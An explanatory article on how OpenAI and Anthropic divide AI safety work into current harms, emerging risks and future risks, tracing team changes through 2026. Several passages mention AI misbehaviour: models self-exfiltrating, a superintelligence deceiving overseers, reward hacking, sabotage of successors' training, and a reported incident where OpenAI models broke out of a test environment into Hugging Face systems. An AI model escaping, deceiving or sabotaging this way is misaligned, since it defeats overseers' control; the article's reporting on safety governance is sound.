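# Dividing AI safety into current harms, emerging risks and future risks, and how AI companies assign the work

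## The three categories and what separates them

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. A company that builds AI has to decide who works on which harms, and one way to do this is to sort them into three categories. Current harms are the damage that deployed systems already do, such as harmful advice, bias, fraud and abuse by users, and privacy leaks, as when a chatbot gives out a stranger's address. Emerging risks are severe dangers that the newest or next models may create, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Future risks come from systems much more capable than people, and the main one is that such a system could escape human control, as some researchers fear. Each category can also be called a "horizon" when it is defined by when the danger is expected.

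The three categories followed an older split between near-term and long-term concerns, which scholars had criticised well before 2023. Aleksander Madry, the head of one of OpenAI's safety teams, still used those terms in December 2023. In his *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), he told a US Senate forum that the company wanted to think about risks "from the more near-term risks to the longer-term ones".

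OpenAI gave the clearest statement of the three-part division in late 2023, when it had a team for each part. Safety Systems worked on current models, Preparedness on frontier models and Superalignment on superintelligence. The Decoder reproduced the company's graphic of this arrangement in *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and later broke up Preparedness, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

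### What each team was for

DeepLearning.AI's article *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* gives two examples of the Safety Systems team's work: protecting users' privacy and stopping models from stating falsehoods. Both problems arise once a model is in customers' hands. OpenAI also had other work under way on present-day problems. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) distinguished the new team's task from OpenAI's existing work on current models and on misuse, economic disruption, disinformation, bias, addiction and overreliance.

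The Preparedness team, led by Madry, was responsible for the models that came next. A frontier model is usually a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which OpenAI posted around the time of the UK AI Safety Summit in November 2023, uses a stricter definition: models that "will exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes every existing model. The team's job was to measure what frontier models could do, attack them internally to find weaknesses (known in the industry as red teaming), and forecast how the dangers would grow. It covered models from the near future up to those with "AGI-level capabilities". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Axios reported in *OpenAI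 touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* that the team then had four people, including Madry, and planned to grow to 15 to 20, about the size of the other two teams.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led Superalignment. OpenAI used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems much smarter than humans, and said it chose the word over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. In 2023, developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and developers use those judgements to train it. People cannot reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are, so OpenAI expected the method to fail for superintelligence.

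The team planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning more capable systems. To do this, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, automate the search for bad behaviour and its causes inside the model, and deliberately train some models to be misaligned to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI set a four-year deadline for the work.

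In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the distinction and read it as three tasks with different solutions. In thezvi's view, a solution to an earlier problem will probably not work on a later one, but a solution to a later problem will sometimes also solve an earlier one.

### Misuse, misalignment and catastrophe

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. In a later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI lists several forms of misuse, including phishing, scams, censorship and surveillance. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or methods that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI defines it more broadly in the same post, to include any behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". That covers a task done with an unwanted side effect as well as an attempt to undermine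 human control. OpenAI ties neither term to a date and writes that the risks of each kind range from "already present to speculative", so the definitions give no reason to treat misuse as a present problem and misalignment as a future one.

OpenAI's Preparedness team dealt with catastrophic risk. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI's rules for rating dangerous capabilities, published on 18 December 2023, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or severely harm many people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition includes human extinction but also covers less extreme harms. OpenAI put no number on "many" until the second version, in April 2025, where the corresponding threshold is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or the same amount of economic damage. Fraud against a single customer falls far below both thresholds, even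 if it involves a new model.

The 2023 framework covers four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which is roughly a model's ability to carry out long tasks, acquire resources and keep itself running without human direction. In each area a model gets a rating of low, medium, high or critical. The ladder for biological and similar weapons is the easiest to follow:

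- Low: the model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines.
- Medium: it gives existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat.
- High: it gives that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat.
- Critical: it enables anyone at all to create a known threat, or an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or it can run the whole process itself once someone connects it to the right equipment.

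OpenAI rated each model before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or below in every area with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. The company's leadership made the decision, though, and the board could reverse it. OpenAI called the thresholds speculative.

### Three criteria in one scheme

So far the teams seem to differ by the models they worked on, but Madry (2023) also distinguished them by who does the harm. His talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, given nine days before the framework came out, presented safety as a spectrum. At one end were bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, which was the concern of Safety Systems. At the other were "bad AIs doing bad things to people", the concern of Superalignment. That left "bad people doing bad things with AI" to Preparedness.

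This account alone doesn't clearly separate Safety Systems from Preparedness, since someone who exploits ChatGPT to do harm is also a bad person doing bad things with AI. Madry's other remarks help somewhat. He tied Safety Systems to OpenAI's own products, but wanted Preparedness to ask how progress in AI affects safety, whether OpenAI or someone else builds it. He also wanted Preparedness to track how bad actors' options change over time. The distinction therefore depends partly on time, because who does the harm is not enough to separate the two teams.

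Journalists who covered the framework also used different criteria. Axios divided the work by time, placing Madry's team between today's tools and future systems that surpass humans. SiliconANGLE, in *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023), divided it by type of model, into current, frontier and superintelligent. The magazine Entrepreneur divided it roughly by release status, into current products, unreleased models and hypothetical future systems.

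All of these are fair descriptions, because OpenAI's division mixes three criteria: when the harm comes, how capable a model must be to cause it, and who causes it. Many concerns fall into the same category under all three criteria, but for others the category depends on which criterion is used.

### Five concerns, sorted three ways

The table sorts five concerns as they looked in late 2023: a model accidentally reveals someone's private data, a swindler uses a model to write a phishing email that tricks its reader into handing over a password, someone gets a model's help in making a pathogen, a model copies itself out of the company that built it, and a superintelligence deceives the people who oversee it. OpenAI published no such list, so the assignments are inferences from the teams' remits and from Madry's talk.

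| Concern | By when the harm comes | By how capable the model must be | By who causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy leak | Safety Systems (already happening) | Safety Systems (current models suffice) | Unclear (nobody intends it) |
| Phishing email | Safety Systems (already happening) | Safety Systems (current models suffice) | Safety Systems or Preparedness (a person) |
| Help with a pathogen | Preparedness (next models) | Preparedness (a frontier model) | Safety Systems or Preparedness (a person) |
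| Model copying itself out | Preparedness (next models) | Preparedness (a frontier model) | Superalignment (the AI) |
| Superintelligence deceiving its overseers | Superalignment (later) | Superalignment (a superintelligence) | Superalignment (the AI) |

The columns for time and capability match in every row because people in 2023 expected capability to rise with the years, so "later" and "more capable" meant much the same thing. Time and capability stop matching when a forecast is wrong, or simply when time passes. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra, its first model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity, after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions (*Safety overview*, 2026). Going by date, Astra's cyber abilities are the responsibility of whoever looks after current products, even though they are at the top of a capability scale that OpenAI drew up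 for future dangers.

A level of capability, rather than a date, separated emerging risks from future risks, and nobody could say when models would reach it. OpenAI assigned models up to AGI level to its Preparedness team, and it wrote in July 2023 that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

Who causes the harm is the criterion that is difficult to apply. The privacy leak involves no bad person and no bad AI, so it has no place on Madry's spectrum, although accidents of this kind were a large part of Safety Systems' work. The leak could be called misalignment, since OpenAI's broad definition covers behaviour that goes against instructions or values, but then it would count as harm by an AI and go to Superalignment, which clearly nobody wanted. If a person deliberately uses a model to extract private data, the concern becomes misuse and may well grow in scale. Preparedness ran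 a public contest for overlooked forms of catastrophic misuse. One of the ten winning entries was on identifying private information that people had discussed or released in public settings, and another was on finding targets for blackmail and scams.

OpenAI gave part of the work on phishing emails to Preparedness, even though phishing seems to be a clear case of current harm. Under the 2023 framework, a model reaches medium in persuasion when it is about as persuasive as typical human writing. The stated reason for this threshold is that such a model would significantly help typical scams and spear phishers, who write to chosen victims. The framework's sample scorecard, whose results are only placeholders, includes a test of whether a model can write a phishing email that gets employees to submit their login details. It makes some sense for one team to measure this ability while another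 deals with the emails that customers send, but this splits a single concern between two teams.

Help with a pathogen raises the same difficulty to a lesser degree. If the would-be attacker uses ChatGPT, Madry's words fit Safety Systems as well as they fit Preparedness. The case belongs to Preparedness because of the capability required and the number of possible deaths.

Deception by a superintelligence is the only concern that goes to the same team in all three columns, mostly because of how the concern is worded. The word "superintelligence" specifies the capability and implies the date. Weaker models can also deceive people, and OpenAI put its tests for deception under persuasion, which its Preparedness team handled.

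### The case of model autonomy

The sharpest conflict is over a model that copies itself out of the company. A model need not be superintelligent to do this. OpenAI rated autonomy as critical if, among other things, a model could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", so the threshold depends on the company's security as well as on the model. A model that leaves on its own initiative is an AI doing harm, which on Madry's account belonged to Superalignment, but OpenAI assigned this risk to Preparedness from the team's beginning. Its 2023 update for the UK summit, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, presented Preparedness as a response to the misuse of frontier models, separate from the challenge of aligning superintelligence, but also listed autonomous replication and adaptation among the risks the team would track.

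OpenAI did have a rationale. Its description of model autonomy first explains that people could use an autonomous model to run misuse on a large scale, adapt it as conditions changed and evade attempts to shut it down. It then adds that autonomy is a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement and acquiring resources. One test can measure a model's ability to copy itself, whether a thief orders it to, which is misuse, or it does so unasked, which is misalignment. Seen this way, Preparedness measured dangerous abilities and Superalignment looked for ways to make models safe. Dividing by kind of work would be a fourth criterion, and probably a more workable one than dividing by who is to blame.

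It does not fit everything in the framework, though. The sample scorecard for autonomy includes a test of whether a model can "reward hack", or get a high score without doing the task as intended. For any model that reached critical before safeguards, OpenAI also asked for dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to. That demand concerns alignment, meaning what a model is inclined to do unprompted, but OpenAI put it in the framework that Preparedness maintained. The company evidently expected some overlap. In the announcement that SiliconANGLE quotes, it promised to track real-world misuse with Safety Systems and "emergent misalignment risks" with Superalignment.

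## How OpenAI has divided safety work since 2023

Before OpenAI had three safety teams, it had a trust and safety division, which technology companies usually rely on to write rules for users and act against people who break them. Dave Willner, who had led similar teams at Facebook and Airbnb, ran the division for a year and a half before moving to an advisory role in July 2023. The Decoder quoted him as saying that he had to choose whether to put his "super intense job" or his young children first. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, took over temporarily, and the company told The Verge that it was looking for a "technically-skilled lead".

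OpenAI later gave up the search. In December 2023, The Information reported that the company was replacing its trust and safety team with three groups called Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment, according to The Verge (*OpenAI split its trust and safety team, creating three separate groups*, 2023).

"Replacing" is only roughly right. OpenAI had announced Superalignment in July, the month Willner stepped down, and a team for aligning superintelligence had little work to take over from people who dealt with abusive users. Preparedness followed in the autumn. Safety Systems came closest to being a successor, but it covered more than current products. According to the same item, OpenAI described the team's job as safely deploying advanced models and AGI.

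OpenAI described the reporting line for Preparedness more fully than any other. When it announced the team, OpenAI asked it to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that would include a governance structure, and that policy seems to have become the Preparedness Framework. On 6 December 2023, Mądry told the Senate forum that the company was creating an internal advisory body. The framework, published twelve days later, named it the Safety Advisory Group. Its members came from across the company, and its duties included overseeing risk assessment and maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies.

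Under the framework, Preparedness sent regular reports to this group, which advised OpenAI's leadership and board. For those reports, OpenAI expected Preparedness to collect proposed safeguards from Safety Systems, Superalignment and the teams for security and policy research. It also made Preparedness responsible for safety drills and for arranging outside audits with another team, Trustworthy AI. The chief executive, Sam Altman, made the day-to-day decisions. The board had fired him a month earlier, but he had soon returned. Axios noted that OpenAI was trying to improve its governance after that episode.

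### The end of Superalignment

The Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Ilya Sutskever, its co-lead and OpenAI's chief scientist, announced in May 2024 that he was leaving. Jan Leike, the other co-lead, resigned a couple of days later (Fortune, 2024) and publicly criticised the company's priorities. OpenAI then dissolved the team, which it had promised a fifth of its computing power. It moved the remaining members into its broader research work (Fortune, 2024). The Information described the change as folding the researchers into the research arm "rather than keep them cloistered".

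OpenAI thus no longer had a separate team for future risks, though some of the researchers stayed. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, led its alignment work until he left in August 2024 for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He told Fortune (2024) that the departures were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up". This is one former employee's count, and it covers AGI safety, which is broader than Superalignment, so it doesn't show how many members of the Superalignment team remained.

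In February 2025, before a summit in Paris, OpenAI described how it divided safety work in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The update still lists a Preparedness team, with much the same job as before. It groups "safety and alignment research teams" together, and makes them responsible for keeping models safe and reliable in use and for researching "scalable, trustworthy AI systems that consistently follow human intent". The second task resembles Superalignment's, but the update never mentions superintelligence. It also doesn't use the three categories. It divides OpenAI's efforts into "frontier" and "non-frontier" risks, and puts product safeguards, such as usage policies and monitoring after release, mostly under "non-frontier".

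### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI had two other teams whose work did not fit the three categories. One, AGI Readiness, advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had been at OpenAI for six years and had previously led policy research. He advised OpenAI's executives and board, and defined readiness roughly as being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially. The team also included an economic research group until shortly before the team ended.

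AGI Readiness is hard to place in one category because it asked whether institutions were fit to handle AI models, a question that applies to current harms, emerging risks and future risks. By contrast, Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment were each responsible for the dangers of one class of models.

Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and politics, reproduced his message to colleagues, which is unusually clear about where the work went:

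- The economic research group moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist.
- The other staff went to various teams.
- Some projects went to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was then building.

Brundage wrote that he wanted to publish more freely and would have more impact outside the company. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and he said that whether the companies were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

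Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead Mission Alignment. Accounts of the team's purpose differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes it as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, a task directed at the company and its public. Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) cites OpenAI's own description, in which the team worked to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", a purpose much closer to alignment research.

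Mission Alignment may not have been Superalignment's successor, although *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (The Next Web, 2026) describes it that way. OpenAI moved Superalignment's researchers into its research arm four months before it created Mission Alignment, and the projects that Brundage mentioned came from AGI Readiness. Mission Alignment was also small, with seven employees at the end.

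OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team by February 2026, after about 16 months, and moved all seven members to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". He told colleagues in July 2026 that he was leaving, after nine years of safety research.

### Preparedness and the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI kept a named team on emerging risks for longer, but the team's leadership changed often. Madry had run Preparedness for less than a year when OpenAI reassigned him in July 2024 to research on reasoning. The company told staff this was a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job appeared much less prominent than the old one.

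The newsletter Obsolete reported in April 2025 that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had taken over as head of the existing team and that Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work. This account is more specific than the newsletter's October 2024 report, which said that OpenAI had given Madry's safety duties to another team and effectively lowered their priority.

Candela stayed for about eight months. In late March 2025 he became what he called an "intern" on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI had not publicly announced Madry's move, and Candela's became known through a LinkedIn post three weeks after it happened.

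When Obsolete asked about Candela's departure, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had gathered "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group". Preparedness work was now spread over several teams, covering areas such as capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, had chaired the group for two months, and the chair was to rotate every year. The spokesperson said Agarwal was in effect running all the governance work, including judging which safeguards a model needed.

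OpenAI's 2023 framework created the Safety Advisory Group to receive reports from the Preparedness team. The restructuring made the group the centre of the system, because it now took evidence from several teams. OpenAI published the second version of the framework on 15 April 2025, the day Obsolete asked its questions. According to The Decoder, the group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. The framework does not list the group's members. A former employee told Obsolete that, even from inside the company, "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it.

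OpenAI went on to hire a new head of Preparedness, although the spokesperson's description might suggest that the team had ended in 2025. In December 2025, nine months after Candela moved, Altman advertised for a "head of preparedness" at $555,000 a year plus equity. Fortune (2025) reported that he named users' mental health and cybersecurity among the harms the person would work to reduce. Mental health is a current harm, so the advertised job covered more than the catastrophic risks OpenAI had set up the team to address. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic, took the post in February 2026.

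### Oversight by the board

The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, has sat above the Safety Advisory Group since May 2024. OpenAI announced it less than ten days after dissolving Superalignment and gave it 90 days to make its first recommendations. Its original members included four of the board's eight directors, Altman among them, and, according to Obsolete, five senior employees.

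Three of those five were Madry for Preparedness, Schulman for alignment and Lilian Weng, who led safety at OpenAI. So for a short time, the people responsible for the three categories sat on one committee. By April 2025, all three had left the company or changed jobs. The other two, the head of security and the chief scientist, remained in the same or similar roles.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, would chair its Safety and Security Committee, and that Altman was no longer on it. OpenAI's February 2025 update gives the committee oversight of major model releases and the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. The Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, makes recommendations to leadership.

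OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and oversees safety and security practices at both organisations. By September 2026 the foundation had added Paul Christiano to the board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He kept his government post, where he is to stay out of all model evaluations and all matters concerning OpenAI.

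### The changing work of Safety Systems

Safety Systems is the only one of the three original teams that has kept its name and whose continued existence is undisputed. Weng headed it until she left in November 2024, and Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded her. According to The Next Web, the team's work under Heidecke extended beyond current harms to model alignment, rule-based reward systems for training models, and the preparedness evaluations for dangerous capabilities that had been the core of Madry's job. So between 2024 and 2026, the team for current models took on some of the work on emerging risks.

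Meanwhile, separate teams handled part of the work on current harms. OpenAI's February 2025 update describes "platform safety teams" that write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, act against violations and pass what they learn to the teams that work on the models. This is close to what a trust and safety division does, so OpenAI either had something like Willner's old division again or had never fully lost it.

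How chatbots behave towards their users also affects current harms, such as overreliance. At OpenAI, a team of about 14 researchers called Model Behavior shaped that behaviour. In August 2025 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the team would join Post Training, a larger research group that improves models after their initial training. TechCrunch, which saw the memo, reported that the team would answer to Max Schwarzer, the head of Post Training. Model Behavior's founding leader, Joanne Jang, moved to a new project within OpenAI. Post Training's main job was improving products, and none of the three safety teams of 2023 was in the new reporting line.

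### The count of safety staff in May 2026

Kolter gave a more recent list of the safety teams under oath. He testified in the court case between Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, and Altman over the company's future. Hayden Field of The Verge reported the testimony in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter named these groups:

- Safety Systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations.
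- Preparedness, which deals with the Preparedness Framework.
- Alignment, which helps train models in ways that "align with human values".
- Model policy, which writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.
- Other teams that carry out investigations.

When asked about Superalignment and AGI Readiness, Kolter said other teams were doing some of that research but, at least in Field's summary, did not say they were doing all of it.

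The figure of 200 is hard to compare with earlier ones. Madry's December 2023 hiring plan implied 45 to 60 people across the three teams, but Kolter's list also includes model policy and investigations. OpenAI had also grown from 770 staff in November 2023 to 1,700 less than a year later, according to the Obsolete Newsletter.

The list still included two names from the 2023 division, Safety Systems and Preparedness. The third group was now called "alignment", with a remit that covers ordinary models as well as any future superintelligence.

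### The merger of safety and research

OpenAI changed the reporting lines again two months later, in July 2026, when Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She was already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, and her title became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Maxwell Zeff reported the changes in Wired, along with Chen's explanation that safety work should be part of developing frontier models.

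The merger put much of the work on all three categories under one executive. Glaese already led alignment, which came closest to being responsible for future risks, and she now led the safety teams as well. Preparedness still had its own head. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) noted that this person, hired earlier in the year, was still on staff.

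Several other people who had led safety work left at about the same time. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Agarwal, who left in July, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been in her job for less than a year. Agarwal's term as chair of the Safety Advisory Group would have ended in early 2026 if OpenAI kept to its one-year rule, so her departure may not have left the group without a chair. Axios also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a "messy reorganization". Details of the arrangement under Glaese may therefore have changed further.

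### The dispute over whether Preparedness still exists

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. The Next Web, citing the report, added that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that OpenAI called the change streamlining. The reported disbanding came within weeks of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the incident.

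An OpenAI spokesperson denied the main claim on 18 August, telling The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. As of that date, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two sides disagree about whether a team called Preparedness still exists. They agree that cybersecurity and biological risk have separate owners, and according to OpenAI's statement, self-improvement has its own owner too. These are the three "Tracked Categories" in the 2025 framework, the areas in which OpenAI formally measures dangerous capabilities. OpenAI therefore divides the work by these categories, whether or not the Preparedness team still exists.

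It is less clear who leads the team, if it exists. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI but now works on the implications of AI that improves itself, which The Next Web describes as a narrower job than running Preparedness. His subject matches the third on the spokesperson's list, so he may be one of the three leaders, but the spokesperson named only Jain, calling her "our head of safety". A month earlier, she was the interim head of Safety Systems.

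In early August, in the first major decision after the change, OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached the framework's critical level. The Next Web noted that the company had not said who made the decision.

The last column of the table is based on the most recent descriptions of the reporting lines, from July and August 2026. Its team names come from Kolter's testimony.

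| Category | Owner in December 2023 | Owner now |
|---|---|---|
| Current harms | Safety Systems | Safety Systems, under Saachi Jain, who reports to Mia Glaese; other teams handle model policy and investigations |
| Emerging risks | Preparedness, under Aleksander Madry | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all under Jain; OpenAI says that Preparedness still exists |
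| Future risks | Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | The alignment team, under Glaese; Dylan Scandinaro works on self-improving AI |

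## How other AI developers divide safety work

AI safety work includes handling harm from released products, testing new models for dangerous capabilities, working on systems beyond human ability, and deciding on release. Anthropic has separate teams for much of this work, but they don't match the three categories of current harms, emerging risks and future risks. One team deals with both spam and biological weapons, and another works on today's models as well as much more capable ones. Google DeepMind came closer to OpenAI's 2023 arrangement, though it put the teams inside one organisation.

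### Anthropic's Safeguards team

Anthropic's Safeguards team handles harm from the company's products, which are built on its Claude models. The team writes the usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, and acts against people who break it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the team's work throughout a model's life cycle. During training, the team advises the staff who adjust the model's behaviour. ThroughLine, an online crisis support company, helped the team work out how Claude should talk about self-harm rather than simply refuse to discuss it.

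Before release, the team tests whether a model follows the usage policy and whether it treats people differently by race, religion or gender. Through such testing, Anthropic found that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help people produce and spread spam, so before launch it added new ways to detect spam and an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

After release, Safeguards runs versions of Claude as classifiers that check conversations for particular kinds of violation. The team can change how Claude responds, warn a user or close an account. It also summarises activity across many conversations, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, may look harmless one message at a time.

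Most of this work concerns current harms, but Safeguards also assesses the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With government and industry partners, it measures "uplift", the extra help a model would give an attacker. OpenAI assigned this kind of test to Preparedness in 2023. Safeguards sorts harms by what they damage, regardless of when they occur, into five categories: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy.

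Anthropic has had a team to handle abuse of its products under at least two names. Anthropic's earlier statement, *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, lists Trust & Safety among the teams leading its safety research. Safeguards has probably taken over that role. In July 2026, Anthropic updated its account of its voluntary commitments and named Safeguards as the team that tests usage rules with outside experts.

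### The Frontier Red Team and the Anthropic Institute

The Frontier Red Team is Anthropic's closest counterpart to Preparedness. It tests how much AI systems can do and tries to anticipate what comes next, mainly in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Its mission, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, is to produce evidence of "emerging risks" and build early versions of defences against them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in one project the team had Claude search the Firefox browser's code for weaknesses, then tested whether it could work out how to exploit them without help.

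In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under Jack Clark, a co-founder who became head of public benefit. The institute also took in the Societal Impacts team, which studies how people use AI, and the Economic Research team, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The Decoder put the combined staff at about 30.

The institute therefore covers both current harms and emerging risks. Its teams all do research, and Anthropic wants the institute to tell the public what the company learns from building frontier models. The institute also started work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system. One question it raised at its launch was who should be told if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

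It is less clear how much the Frontier Red Team contributes to release decisions. Anthropic's main safety policy leaves risk assessment to "internal subject matter experts" without naming a team. The Frontier Red Team may run some of the tests that a release depends on, or it may mostly produce evidence for governments and the public. Safeguards is responsible for at least some of the pre-release tests.

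### Alignment and interpretability

Anthropic's closest team to Superalignment is Alignment, also known as Alignment Science, though none of the five teams on the company's *Research* page is a direct counterpart. Alignment's task, according to the page, is to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones "helpful, honest, and harmless".

That team also does a lot of work on the current product. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, it develops training methods for Claude and shapes the character Claude presents to users. In October 2026 it published examples of Claude taking unintended actions in tests and in internal use. OpenAI's 2023 scheme would have split this work between teams. Anthropic's arrangement makes sense if methods that work on current models also help with later ones, which remains an open question.

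The interpretability team is separate and defined by its method, which is to try to understand how language models work internally. This knowledge could help with biased answers today or a deceptive superintelligence later, so the team doesn't fit neatly into any one category. Anthropic plans to assess Claude's behaviour regularly, using both interpretability and attempts to fool its own auditing methods.

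### How Anthropic sorts the most severe risks

Teams are only part of the division. Anthropic also has a policy for catastrophic risks, by which it means harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets thresholds for four kinds of danger:

- Known chemical or biological weapons: a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them.
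- New chemical or biological weapons: a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
- Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: people rely heavily on a model with access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- Automated research: AI could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

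The first two fit the category of emerging risks. The third looks like a future risk because it concerns an AI acting against its developers, but Anthropic expects it to arise first inside AI companies. A model used there could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The model would need only a "moderate capacity" for pursuing goals and for subterfuge, so it could reach this threshold without being superintelligent.

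The policy's fourth threshold comes closest to separating emerging risks from future risks. For now, Anthropic applies it only to AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

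"Doubling" here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and what they get from each unit of it every year, for a ninefold annual gain. Doubling the pace would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year. This is much more demanding than doubling each researcher's output, which might speed up progress only somewhat.

The four thresholds do not include cyberattacks, although the Frontier Red Team spends much of its time on them. Anthropic covers them in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and other regulations. The framework also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control over it, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic addresses less severe harms mainly through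 its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

Anthropic brings the results together when it releases a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, covers all three categories. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the first weapons threshold but not the second, with some uncertainty. It raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Results on everyday matters such as bias and users' wellbeing were mixed compared with the previous model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with stricter limits on biology and cybersecurity, and restricted direct access to Mythos to users it had vetted.

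### Who decides at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy a model, reviews major contracts and checks whether the work has enough resources. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Its experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

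The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, normally receive the report only after this decision. But both must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The extra check is sensible, since a company under commercial pressure could use this argument to justify doing almost anything its competitors do.

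The argument has mattered more since February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it makes no unconditional promise to follow those recommendations. It reasons that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops.

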